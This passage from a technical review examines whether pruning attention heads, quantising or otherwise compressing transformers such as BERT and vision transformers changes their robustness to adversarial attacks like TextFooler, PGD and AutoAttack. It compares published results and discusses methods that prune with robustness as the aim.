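Comparisons of ordinary models matter less if adversarial training removes the differences, because anyone who expects attacks would use such training. In what they call a preliminary experiment, Shao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. They fine-tuned a vision transformer and trained two convolutional networks for 20 epochs each, using either PGD examples or TRADES, which penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked versions of an image.

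| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | PGD | 77.3% | 44.4% |
| WideResNet | PGD | 80.3% | 48.4% |
| Vision transformer | PGD | 85.9% | 47.6% |
| ResNet18 | TRADES | 77.6% | 44.9% |
| WideResNet | TRADES | 81.6% | 49.3% |
| Vision transformer | TRADES | 85.0% | 49.2% |

The transformer and the larger convolutional network, WideResNet, scored within one point of each other under AutoAttack. The transformer had higher clean accuracy, but it also had a head start from ImageNet pretraining. Shao and colleagues suspect that it needs more data or longer training to benefit fully. They trained for far fewer passes than usual, so the result doesn't settle which design is better. But if attention gave a large built-in protection against attacks of this size, the transformer should have shown some of it here.

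The comparison also shows that the earlier differences matter little at this scale. Without adversarial training, a WideResNet that kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.003 fell to zero at 0.03. With adversarial training, nearly half of its answers stayed correct under AutoAttack at a limit slightly above 0.03.

### Differences between models with the same heads

If heads were the main source of robustness, models with the same heads should be about equally robust. Shao and colleagues tested four transformers that differ mainly in their training. Each has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. The table compares them with three networks that have no attention heads, all under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.001.

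| Model | Heads per layer | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B, trained with heavy image augmentation | 12 | 81.3% | 20.4% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on 14 million images | 12 | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| DeiT-B, taught by a convolutional network | 12 | 81.8% | 42.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 12 | 76.7% | 59.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S | none | 82.7% | 15.9% |
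| SEResNet50 | none | 75.7% | 21.6% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | none | 73.8% | 34.5% |

The four transformers' results span 39 points. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which gave the best result, seeks weights whose loss stays low under small changes to them. MLP-Mixer beat the DeiT-B trained with augmentation by 14 points, and SEResNet50, a ResNet with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, roughly matched it. Twelve heads in every layer are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of robustness.

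The fixed-width experiment of Mao and colleagues is still the best-controlled estimate of how the number of heads affects robustness. Increasing DeiT-Ti's heads from the standard three to eight raised accuracy by 2.9 points under FGSM and 2.0 under PGD. Other changes to the same small model improved robustness more without adding heads. DeiT-Ti normally collects information for its final answer in an extra position called the class token. Averaging the output of all patches instead raised accuracy by 6.1 points under FGSM and 5.8 under PGD, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.2. Adding a convolution to the feed-forward layers raised accuracy by 9.6 points under FGSM and 6.5 under PGD. An engineer who removes heads and changes any of these other parts at the same time could easily attribute the effect of one change to the other.

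## Models pruned for accuracy and then attacked

The simplest way to test whether pruning heads weakens a model is to attack the same model before and after pruning. Two 2021 experiments on BERT-base come closest to this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, removing 45% of the heads left accuracy under attack almost unchanged, but in the other, removing 19% eliminated about half of the model's small advantage over guessing on a challenge set. Nobody seems to have published a test of head pruning with a strong attack on full-sized vision transformers.

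### BERT under TextFooler

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of compressing BERT in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI and used Michel and colleagues' method to remove 45% of its heads, or about 65 of 144. They then attacked each compressed model separately with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. Each model therefore faced examples made for it, which is a harder test than facing examples made for another model.

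They retrained the pruned model either by ordinary fine-tuning on the correct labels or by knowledge distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the original model's output probabilities. They also tested quantisation, which keeps every head but stores each of the model's numbers in only 8 bits.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Queries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-base | 84.5% | 8.1% | 89.6 |
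| 45% of heads removed | 80.9% | 9.1% | 90.5 |
| Heads removed, then fine-tuned | 83.2% | 7.2% | 83.2 |
| Heads removed, then distilled | 84.2% | 8.3% | 90.5 |
| Heads removed, distilled, then quantised | 80.8% | 38.4% | 90.9 |
| Quantised | 80.7% | 40.2% | 91.6 |
| Quantised, then fine-tuned | 82.9% | 7.1% | 84.5 |
| Quantised, then distilled | 84.1% | 7.5% | 86.1 |

Before retraining, the pruned model had lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy, so some of the pruned heads were not redundant even on ordinary inputs. The distilled version is a better test of redundant heads because its clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of the original model's. Its accuracy under attack was 8.3%, compared with 8.1% for the original.

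The one-point gain from pruning without retraining is too small to mean much. It exceeds the variation of about 0.1 points between runs, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many sentence pairs they attacked. With 1,000 pairs, a score near 8% would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. The result was similar on a second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where accuracy under attack rose from 7.5% to 8.1% while clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.4%.

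Fine-tuning after pruning had the opposite effect. Accuracy under attack fell to 7.2%, below the original model's, and the attack needed 7% fewer queries. The missing heads may not be the cause, because the quantised model kept all its heads and still fell to 7.1% after fine-tuning. Giving the original model the same extra training would have shown whether the training alone lowers robustness, but Xu and colleagues did not do this.

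### The floor effect

The original model had almost no robustness to lose. TextFooler defeated it on about nine in ten of the inputs it had classified correctly, leaving its accuracy at 8.1%. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, but an attack can push accuracy below that because it keeps searching for a change that makes the model answer wrongly. Pruning could have lowered accuracy under attack by at most 8.1 points, however much damage it did (a floor effect).

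Accuracy under attack also does not show changes in how easily a model is fooled. Suppose TextFooler had to replace four words in a sentence to fool the original model but only one to fool the pruned model. Both count as failures, so the score stays the same. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy and the number of queries. *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced TextFooler, also measured the share of words the attack changed, which could have revealed such a difference.

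Invalid examples probably lower the score further, because replacing a word can change whether one sentence follows from another. Xu and colleagues report no human checks like those for *Adversarial GLUE*.

The test could still detect some damage. Xu and colleagues kept only six of BERT's 12 layers and fine-tuned the resulting model, which scored 81.1% on clean inputs and 4.4% under attack. The model with 45% of its heads removed scored 7.2% under attack after fine-tuning. Removing heads did less harm than removing half the layers, but the experiment can't rule out that it did some.

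### The quantised model

Quantisation changed the result far more than head pruning did. It raised accuracy under TextFooler from 8.1% to 40.2%, but the gain disappeared when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the quantised model. They suggest that rounding the weights acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from overfitting its training data, and that fine-tuning makes the model overfit again. They see a similar but smaller effect in the pruned model, whose accuracy rose to 9.1% and fell to 7.2% after fine-tuning.

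Another interpretation, which Xu and colleagues don't discuss, is that quantisation disrupted the attack. TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring small changes in the model's output scores. Rounding errors may hide these changes or create misleading ones, so the attack replaces the wrong words. The model would then look robust even though many adversarial examples still exist.

Low precision alone can't explain the jump, because a model that Xu and colleagues quantised during its original fine-tuning kept only 6.8%. If something disrupted the attack, it was probably rounding error that the model had not learned to compensate for. Clean accuracy fits this explanation, since it was 80.7% straight after quantisation and 83.4% in the model that had trained with the rounding.

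Research on defences makes this interpretation more plausible. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) adds random noise to a text classifier's internal vectors. A film-review classifier with noise in the output of every attention layer was 90.8% accurate on clean reviews and 30.2% accurate under TextFooler. Random noise contains no information about films, so such a defence probably works largely by misleading the attack's search. Compression can also interfere with attacks that follow gradients. According to *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), earlier experiments found that reducing a network's weights to single bits hides those gradients.

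One could test the two explanations by giving the quantised model the adversarial sentences that TextFooler found for the original. If quantisation only disrupts the search, most of those sentences should still fool the quantised model. Xu and colleagues did not try this. Until someone does, the one-point gain from removing heads is poor evidence that a smaller model is harder to fool, because removing heads might also only disrupt the search.

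### BERT on a challenge set

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) removed fewer heads and used a different test. While fine-tuning BERT-base on MultiNLI for five passes through the data, they pruned 28 of its 144 heads, chosen by the gradient score. They stopped there because removing more heads significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs.

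They then tested the models on HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs. HANS targets the assumption that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other, a shortcut that works well on ordinary data. It fails on pairs such as "The nurse was thanked by the lawyer" and "The nurse thanked the lawyer", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. HANS has only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%, and a model that always answers "follows" would get the same score.

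| Model | Heads | MultiNLI | HANS | Points above chance | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 144 | 84.2% | 59.8% | 9.8 | |
| Pruned, version 1 | 116 | 84.1% | 55.5% | 5.5 | 44% |
| Pruned, version 2 | 116 | 84.2% | 53.7% | 3.7 | 62% |
| Pruned, version 3 | 116 | 84.0% | 55.3% | 5.3 | 46% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies that Du and colleagues report. The 28 heads look redundant on MultiNLI in every version, but removing them reduced the model's advantage over guessing on HANS by between 44% and 62%.

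Du and colleagues measure the same change with a ratio they call relative bias:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{bias}} = \frac{(F_{\mathrm{dev}}-F_{\mathrm{OOD}})/F_{\mathrm{dev}}\ \text{for the compressed model}}{(F_{\mathrm{dev}}-F_{\mathrm{OOD}})/F_{\mathrm{dev}}\ \text{for BERT-base}}$$

Here $F_{\mathrm{dev}}$ is accuracy on ordinary inputs and $F_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is accuracy on the challenge set. A value above 1 means the gap between the two has widened. The three pruned models scored 1.17, 1.25 and 1.18. These values are less modest than they look, because a model with BERT's MultiNLI accuracy that guessed on HANS would score only 1.40.

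Du and colleagues tested head pruning on only one task and did not compare their results with pruning randomly chosen heads. They averaged three runs without reporting how much the runs varied, and an earlier study they cite found large differences in generalisation between BERT models with similar ordinary test scores. All three pruned versions did worse than the original, so chance is a less likely explanation for the drop.

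Training time is another possible cause. Du and colleagues note that longer training can improve accuracy on challenge sets. The pruned models had the same five training passes as the original but spent part of them recovering from the loss of heads, so they may have had less time to learn the harder cases.

### Shortcuts and hard examples

Du and colleagues argue that the loss occurs because compressed models rely more on shortcuts. To test this, they divided MultiNLI's ordinary test examples into easy and hard ones. An example counts as easy if a model given only the second sentence of the pair can predict the label. Such a model can't compare the two sentences, so it must be using an accidental clue in the wording.

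Du and colleagues found that BERT with 40% of its weights removed got 91.0% of the easy examples right and 74.9% of the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. With 85% removed, the gap grew to 22.7 points. They also found that the compressed models were overconfident on easy examples.

Du and colleagues ran this analysis on models with individual weights removed, not on the models with fewer heads. Extending the explanation to heads is reasonable but untested. The growing gap is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because they report that training became unstable beyond 70% sparsity. Any badly damaged model is likely to fail on the hard examples first, whether or not it has come to rely more on shortcuts.

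The gradient score could make the problem worse because it is an average over ordinary inputs. If word overlap gives the right answer for most sentences, a head that distinguishes "thanked" from "was thanked by" may be among the first to be pruned.

The drop in HANS accuracy may have little to do with attention heads in particular. Removing 20% of BERT's individual weights also lowered its HANS accuracy to 55.5%, while MultiNLI accuracy rose slightly to 84.4%. The same weight pruning had a smaller effect on two challenge sets for checking factual claims, where accuracy went from 58.9% to 57.0% and from 64.5% to 64.6%.

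Du and colleagues argue that reduced size alone doesn't explain the loss, since their three models with 116 heads had different HANS scores. Those differences show that size doesn't determine the score exactly, but it could still be the main cause, because all three models scored well below the original model.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The results probably differ mainly because the tests differ. The amount of pruning can't explain the gap, since Xu and colleagues removed more than twice as many heads and found less harm. TextFooler changes words in ways meant to preserve the meaning, and tests whether the model's answer stays the same. HANS tests whether a model can detect a change in meaning that comes from sentence structure when the words are nearly the same. A head that tracks sentence structure could be essential for HANS but of little use against synonym swaps.

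HANS also left more room for pruned models to lose accuracy, because TextFooler had already fooled the original model on most inputs. BERT's advantage on HANS was only 9.8 points, but pruning removed about half of it. The HANS questions were chosen in advance, whereas TextFooler searched for new failures in each model.

Retraining explains part of the apparent conflict. Du and colleagues pruned during fine-tuning, whereas Xu and colleagues found their small gain in a model they had not retrained. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned model on the labels, it also became slightly less robust than the original. Distillation removed that loss, perhaps because the original model's probabilities contain more information than the labels.

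The two experiments are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that head pruning can weaken BERT's handling of sentence structure without making it much easier to fool with synonyms. The synonym result is much less certain, though, because BERT was already so easy to fool before pruning.

### Compressed language models since 2021

Later researchers have mostly tested other kinds of compression, or used fixed test sets instead of attacks fitted to the model. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) tested pruned versions of BERT against TextFooler and two other attacks, one that introduces misspellings and one that uses BERT to suggest replacement words. However, it removed individual weights rather than whole heads. Similar attacks on head-pruned models would show whether Xu and colleagues' result depends on TextFooler.

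*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) removed whole layers from LLaMA-2-7B, a much larger language model from Meta, and tested what it calls adversarial reasoning on ANLI. ANLI is a challenge set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, so the test was not an attack on the pruned model.

*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) used GSM-Plus, a fixed set of altered mathematics problems. Pruned models did much worse on it, while quantisation made little difference. The pruned models also scored zero on a separate test of intermediate reasoning, so they had lost far more than robustness. The quantisation result is consistent with rounding having disrupted TextFooler, since rounding can't interfere with an attack when the test questions are fixed. However, the models and tasks were too different from those of Xu and colleagues to show whether it did.

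In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, as in some earlier work on head pruning, "robustness" only means keeping ordinary accuracy after pruning. When half the heads were removed from RoBERTa-large, accuracy on a difficult inference task fell to 47.3% under every reported method, which is close to random guessing.

### Attacks that transfer between a model and its pruned copy

An adversarial example made for one model often works on another, and a pruned copy shares most of its weights with the original, so an attacker may not need access to the pruned model. If a company prunes a public model and keeps the result private, the attacker can still make adversarial examples using the public version.

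A simple calculation shows why such attacks can work and why they are usually weaker than direct ones. Let $g$ be the gradient of the original model's loss with respect to the input and $g'$ the gradient of the pruned model's loss. If an attacker runs FGSM on the original, the pruned model's loss rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon\sum_i g'_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

Suppose the entries of $g'$ all have the same size and the two gradients have the same sign for a fraction $p$ of the input values. The transferred attack then increases the loss by $2p-1$ times as much as a direct attack on the pruned model would. With $p = 0.9$, the transferred attack is 80% as effective, and with $p = 0.5$ it has no effect. Heavier pruning tends to change the gradient more, so transferred attacks weaken even if the pruned model is just as easy to attack directly.

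*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) tested pruned networks with transferred attacks, but none of the networks had attention heads removed. It concluded that pruning does not significantly reduce or improve robustness. This result is stronger evidence that attacks transfer between models than that pruning is safe.

Agreement on ordinary inputs gives a rough idea of how much a pruned model differs from the original. Xu and colleagues found that BERT with 45% of its heads removed disagreed with the original on 12.2% of inputs, even though their accuracies differed by only 3.6 points. Distillation raised agreement from 87.8% to 93.3%, which might also help attacks transfer, but they did not test this.

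Experiments on other kinds of network offer little guidance on what to expect from head pruning. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed research on compression and found that the results contradict each other. Differences in retraining are one likely reason. *Beyond Pruning Criteria* (2024) pruned VGG-16, a convolutional image network, and attacked it with FGSM and PGD. The rule for choosing what to remove had a fairly small effect, while fine-tuning, especially on adversarial examples, had a large one.

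### Parekh's compressed vision transformers

Parekh's web article *Pruned but Not Protected* claims that magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, first removes the attention heads that matter most under attack. The article attributes this finding to a paper on compressed image models, but that paper contains no such experiment.

In *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022) pruned image patches rather than heads or weights. They trained versions of DeiT that keep 70%, 60% or 50% of the patches at each pruning stage. A small added module predicts which patches are least informative and drops them as the image passes through the network. Every attention head stays in place, and the model doesn't get smaller. They did not measure any individual head.

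The claim about heads is also doubtful. All the heads in a standard vision transformer layer have the same number of parameters, so none is more "parameter-intensive" than the others, contrary to what the article suggests. And magnitude pruning rarely removes a whole head.

The article's claims about how attacks transfer between models are better supported. Parekh and colleagues created universal perturbations, single patterns of pixel changes meant to fool a model on most images. Patterns made on the original DeiT usually worked on the pruned versions too, though less well as more patches were dropped. They attribute the decline to pruning, which they say distorted the model's structure. The article also says that attacks transfer more readily between compressed versions than between different architectures, but the paper compared only DeiT models and their compressed versions.

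In their results section, Parekh and colleagues describe pruned models as more sensitive to attack than the original, but in their conclusion they write that heavy pruning makes attacks less effective. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the first refers to attacks made on the pruned models and the second to attacks transferred from the original, a distinction they don't draw.

Universal perturbations are also a weak test, because one pattern has to work on many images. PGD and AutoAttack search for a separate change to each image and usually find failures that a universal pattern misses.

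Other compression methods gave mixed results in the same paper. Models that share weights between layers were more robust than the originals, contrary to the article's claim that compression preserves or increases vulnerability. Quantised models were more vulnerable to simple black-box attacks such as added noise, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found for BERT under TextFooler. A result for one attack on one kind of model therefore can't be generalised to all compression.

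Parekh's practical advice is still sound: engineers should test the compressed model separately and include attacks transferred from the original.

### Head pruning in vision transformers

Researchers have removed many heads from vision transformers, but they have usually tested the pruned models on ordinary, unfamiliar or corrupted images rather than adversarial ones. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* removed two, four, six or eight of the 12 heads in each layer of ViT-B/16. Without retraining, the model became less accurate and worse at recognising images unlike its training data. Fine-tuning largely restored both abilities.

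That experiment also compared two ways of ranking heads. After fine-tuning, a gradient-based ranking preserved accuracy better, while a ranking based on the model's internal circuits was better for recognising unfamiliar images. The best heads to keep therefore depended on the test, even though neither test involved an attack.

*HEART-VIT* (2025) removed half the heads and half the image patches from ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16. The paper uses "robustness" to mean that a pruned model's internal vectors stay close to those of the unpruned model. In ViT-B/16, the vector used for the final answer had a cosine similarity above 0.992 with the original. Like the stability measure of Choi and colleagues, this similarity doesn't measure resistance to attacks.

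*When Token Compression Breaks* (2026) tested pruned vision transformers on segmentation, the task of labelling each part of an image. It used image corruptions that were not chosen to fool the model.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have removed heads from a full-sized vision transformer and then attacked it with PGD or AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues removed a head from a 1,218-parameter transformer and attacked it with PGD, but that model is far too small to establish what would happen in a practical one.

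A larger experiment would have to avoid the floor effect that limited the BERT study. *ProTransformer* (2024) reports that an unpruned DeiT model classified 97.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack. Under PGD, its accuracy fell to 39.0% at a perturbation limit of 1/255, 0.4% at 4/255 and zero at the usual 8/255. Testing a pruned version at 8/255 could not show whether pruning had made the model less robust, because accuracy was already zero, but at 1/255 accuracy could still rise or fall noticeably.

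The other solution is to start with an adversarially trained model. *S2AP* did this with a vision transformer that has eight layers of six heads. It used adversarial examples rather than clean accuracy to choose which 20%, 40% or 60% of the weights to remove, then ran AutoAttack at 8/255. The missing test could use the same setup but rank the model's 48 heads on clean images and remove the lowest-ranked ones.

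## Pruning with robustness as the aim

Removing parts of BERT can make it much harder to fool if the engineer uses adversarial examples to choose which parts to remove. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, removed a sixth of its heads and 40% of its feed-forward neurons. On film reviews, the pruned model kept 63.8% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, while the unpruned model kept 11.8%. When they repeated the procedure without adversarial examples, accuracy under attack was 6.4%. However, most methods of this kind remove single weights, and this one removes neurons along with heads, so its results don't isolate the effect of removing heads.

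### Scoring heads on attacked inputs

The simplest change is to keep the gradient importance score and average it over adversarial examples instead of ordinary inputs. If $\delta^*(x)$ is the change that an attack finds for input $x$, the score of head $h$ becomes

$$I_h^{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x+\delta^*(x))}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

In the invented layer with heads A, B and C, the scores on clean inputs were 0.40, 0.25 and 0.02, so C was pruned first. Suppose the scores on attacked inputs are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.30. Pruning by these scores would remove B first, and C would matter almost as much as A.

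Because the score is an absolute value, C's 0.30 means that removing C would either raise or lower the loss under attack by roughly 0.30. C may be counteracting the attack, or the attack may be working through C, in which case pruning C would help. The signed estimate $-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\xi_h$ distinguishes the two cases, because it is positive when removing the head would raise the loss.

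The score also keeps the adversarial example fixed, whereas a real attacker adapts to the pruned model and can do at least as much damage:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta;\,\xi_h=0)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}(x+\delta^*(x);\,\xi_h=0)$$

It is therefore safer to remove heads in stages and attack the smaller model again before each new ranking.

### Combining the two scores

A model in use has to handle both ordinary and attacked inputs, so an engineer needs a rule that takes account of both scores. Different rules give different answers in the invented example:

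| Rule | A | B | C | Pruned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 | C |
| Attacked-input score | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | B |
| Average of the two | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.16 | C |
| Larger of the two | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | B |

Pruning by the weighted average removes head C unless the attacked-input score gets more than about 53% of the weight. Using the larger of the two scores protects any head that matters in either setting. It also shows that none of these heads is redundant in both settings, so it may be best to keep all three.

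Social bias poses a similar problem. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, ranked heads by their effects on both bias and performance. They measured bias by how much the toxicity of a model's text differs between social groups, and performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For each head they calculated

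$$z_{\mathrm{ppl}}(h) = \mathrm{ppl}(\text{with } h) - \mathrm{ppl}(\text{without } h)$$

and the same difference for bias. They protected a share $\gamma$ of the heads, those whose removal raised perplexity most. Among the others, they pruned the heads that added most to bias.

Zayed and colleagues pruned attention heads based on fairness as well as performance, which reduced gender bias by 8% to 39.5% in six language models with 88 million to 7 billion parameters. Performance fell only slightly, even though they did not fine-tune the models afterward. Existing head-pruning methods, which consider only performance, did not make the models fairer.

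In the example, $\gamma$ changes which head the rule removes. If the rule protects one head based on clean performance, it keeps A and then removes B based on the attacked-input score. If it protects two, it keeps A and B and removes C, even though C is important under attack. Zayed and colleagues chose $\gamma$ using separate validation data, and an engineer concerned with attacks could do the same.

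### Robust early-bird tickets

In pruning research, a "ticket" is a subnetwork that can match the full network when trained on its own. An early-bird ticket is one that researchers can identify near the start of training. Xi and colleagues looked for tickets that are also robust.

They multiplied the output of each head by a learned coefficient $c_H$, placed where the switch $\xi_h$ would be, and did the same for each feed-forward neuron with a coefficient $c_F$. They then trained the coefficients together with BERT's weights $\theta$ on adversarial examples, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero:

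$$\min_{\theta,c}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x+\delta;\theta,c),y\bigr)+\lambda_H\|c_H\|_1+\lambda_F\|c_F\|_1$$

Here $\delta$ changes the vectors that represent the words, not the words themselves. Xi and colleagues found it with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training with PGD that needs less computation.

The coefficients define a mask, the list of parts to keep. Xi and colleagues compared the current mask with the previous one every twentieth of a pass through the training data. They stopped the search once the normalised difference had stayed below 0.1 for both heads and neurons in five consecutive comparisons. The mask typically settled after 0.15 to 0.3 of a pass. The 0.1 threshold is fairly loose for heads. If it refers to the share of mask entries that differ, seven of the 24 heads marked for removal could still change between checks.

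They removed the 24 heads with the smallest coefficients, out of 144, but kept at least one in every layer. They also removed 20% to 40% of the neurons, depending on the dataset, then reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned the model normally for ten passes. The reset discards what the weights learned from adversarial examples during the search, so any gain over ordinary BERT should come from the choice of heads and neurons.

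The table shows accuracy on IMDB (film reviews), SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and AG News (news topics). TextBugger introduces misspellings and changes words, and BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacement words. The ordinary tickets come from EarlyBERT, an earlier method that doesn't account for attacks, and have the same number of parts removed.

| Data | Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
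|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Unpruned | 92.1% | 11.8% | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| IMDB | Unpruned, FreeLB training | 93.2% | 35.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| IMDB | Ordinary ticket | 91.9% | 3.4% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| IMDB | Robust ticket | 91.8% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| SST-2 | Unpruned | 92.2% | 17.9% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| SST-2 | Unpruned, FreeLB training | 91.7% | 29.4% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| SST-2 | Ordinary ticket | 92.3% | 13.4% | 37.7% | 9.9% |
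| SST-2 | Robust ticket | 92.8% | 28.8% | 46.3% | 22.7% |
| AG News | Unpruned | 94.6% | 28.6% | 45.2% | 17.6% |
| AG News | Unpruned, FreeLB training | 95.0% | 34.8% | 54.2% | 20.4% |
| AG News | Ordinary ticket | 94.5% | 32.8% | 46.6% | 21.2% |
| AG News | Robust ticket | 94.4% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 32.2% |

The robust tickets beat unpruned BERT under every attack while staying within 0.6 points of its clean accuracy. They don't consistently beat adversarial training, since FreeLB does slightly better on SST-2 and better under TextBugger on AG News.

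Training, including the search, took between one-fourteenth and one-seventh as long as PGD adversarial training. Most of that saving comes from training without adversarial examples after the search, since ordinary fine-tuning of the full model is already 6.8 to 10.1 times as fast as PGD training.

Xi and colleagues also removed randomly chosen parts of the model. Clean accuracy stayed above 90% on all three datasets, but accuracy under TextFooler fell to 6.2% on IMDB, 9.1% on SST-2 and 19.4% on AG News.

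### How much the heads contribute

The comparison with unpruned BERT can't isolate the heads. The 24 heads contain about 4.7 million weights, while the neurons removed for IMDB contain about 22.6 million. A more useful comparison varies where the heads come from and keeps their number fixed. Xi and colleagues either removed two heads from every layer or ranked all 144 together, and did the same for neurons. These are the results under TextFooler:

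| Data | How neurons were removed | Two heads per layer | Heads ranked across the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Same share per layer | 1.2% | 35.4% |
| IMDB | Ranked across the model | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| SST-2 | Same share per layer | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| SST-2 | Ranked across the model | 24.3% | 28.8% |
| AG News | Same share per layer | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| AG News | Ranked across the model | 39.6% | 41.0% |

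Ranking heads across the whole model was better in every row, though often by less than two points. In the first row, the choice of heads made a 34-point difference under attack, while clean accuracy was nearly the same (91.5% and 91.6%). This is direct evidence that equally accurate models with the same number of heads can differ greatly in robustness.

However, both columns use coefficients learned on attacked inputs, so the table doesn't compare them with coefficients learned on clean inputs. Xi and colleagues made that comparison only for heads and neurons together. When the search used no adversarial examples, accuracy under TextFooler was 6.4% on IMDB, 13.9% on SST-2 and 31.0% on AG News.

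### Removing single weights from BERT

*Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* applies the same idea to individual weights. It gives every weight in the heads and feed-forward layers a random gate, like the ones Voita and colleagues attached to whole heads. The weights stay fixed while the gates train on adversarial examples for 20 passes. The method then removes the weights whose gates are closest to closed, resets the rest to their pre-trained values and fine-tunes them normally.

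The table gives accuracy under TextFooler when the gates learned from ordinary or from attacked inputs:

| Data | Weights removed | Unpruned BERT | Gates trained on ordinary inputs | Gates trained on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 20% | 12.2% | 5.4% | 55.6% |
| AG News | 40% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 28.5% |
| SST-2 | 30% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 26.7% |

The two pruned versions differed by at most 0.4 points in clean accuracy. The researchers tried sparsity levels from 10% to 90% and reported the one with the best robustness. This choice favours their method, but the gap between the last two columns is too large for it to explain.

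They also tested whether the removed weights did harm just by being there or because of their pre-trained values. They kept the full BERT and replaced the weights outside the ticket with random numbers before fine-tuning. On SST-2, after ten fine-tuning passes instead of the usual three, this model kept 27.5% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly more than the ticket itself. On IMDB it reached only 18.6%. At least on SST-2, much of the harm seems to come from the weights' pre-trained values.

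Li, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Pruning*, also remove single weights, but they don't use attacked inputs to choose them. They first build a robust model by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned BERTs, adding a model only if the average doesn't become less robust. They then prune each layer so that its output stays as close as possible to the original:

$$\min_{\hat W}\;\|WX-\hat WX\|^2 \quad\text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights in } \hat W$$

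Here $X$ contains the layer's inputs for 256 to 1,024 ordinary sentences. After each deletion, the method adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, and it accounts for errors in earlier layers when it prunes later ones. It needs no retraining.

With half the weights removed, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.4% to 43.1% on SST-2 and from 44.4% to 53.2% on IMDB, and stayed at 48.5% on AG News. Li and colleagues argue that robustness depends on how much pre-trained knowledge survives pruning. Preserving that knowledge can't explain the increases, because a perfect copy of the original model would be no more robust than the original. They attribute the increases to sparsity acting as a regulariser. Pruning errors may also have disrupted TextFooler's search, as rounding errors may have done in the quantised BERT described earlier.

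Li and colleagues also report that their method beats robust early-bird tickets at 50% sparsity, scoring 43.1% on SST-2 against the tickets' 15.6%. This is weak evidence about pruning heads, because Li and colleagues pruned the tickets more heavily than Xi and colleagues recommend, and the "structured" variant of their own method keeps 32 of every 64 neighbouring weights, which doesn't remove any heads.

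### Adversarial pruning of image models

Research on image models uses stronger attacks, but mostly on networks without attention. In October 2025, *S2AP* described its vision transformer experiment as the first test of adversarial pruning on such an architecture, although the two BERT experiments date from 2022.

The method builds on an existing one called HYDRA, which gives each weight a score $s$ and keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores. At every step, HYDRA attacks the pruned model with PGD and adjusts the scores to lower the resulting loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$, leaving the weights $w$ unchanged. A tiny change in the scores can alter which weights survive. *S2AP* therefore looks for scores that still work after a small worst-case shift $z$:

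$$\min_s\;\max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\;\hat{\mathcal{L}}\bigl(w\odot M(s+z,k)\bigr)$$

$M$ is the mask that the scores produce, $\gamma$ limits the shift, and $l$ runs over the layers. The formula does not require one score per weight, so an engineer could use one score per head instead.

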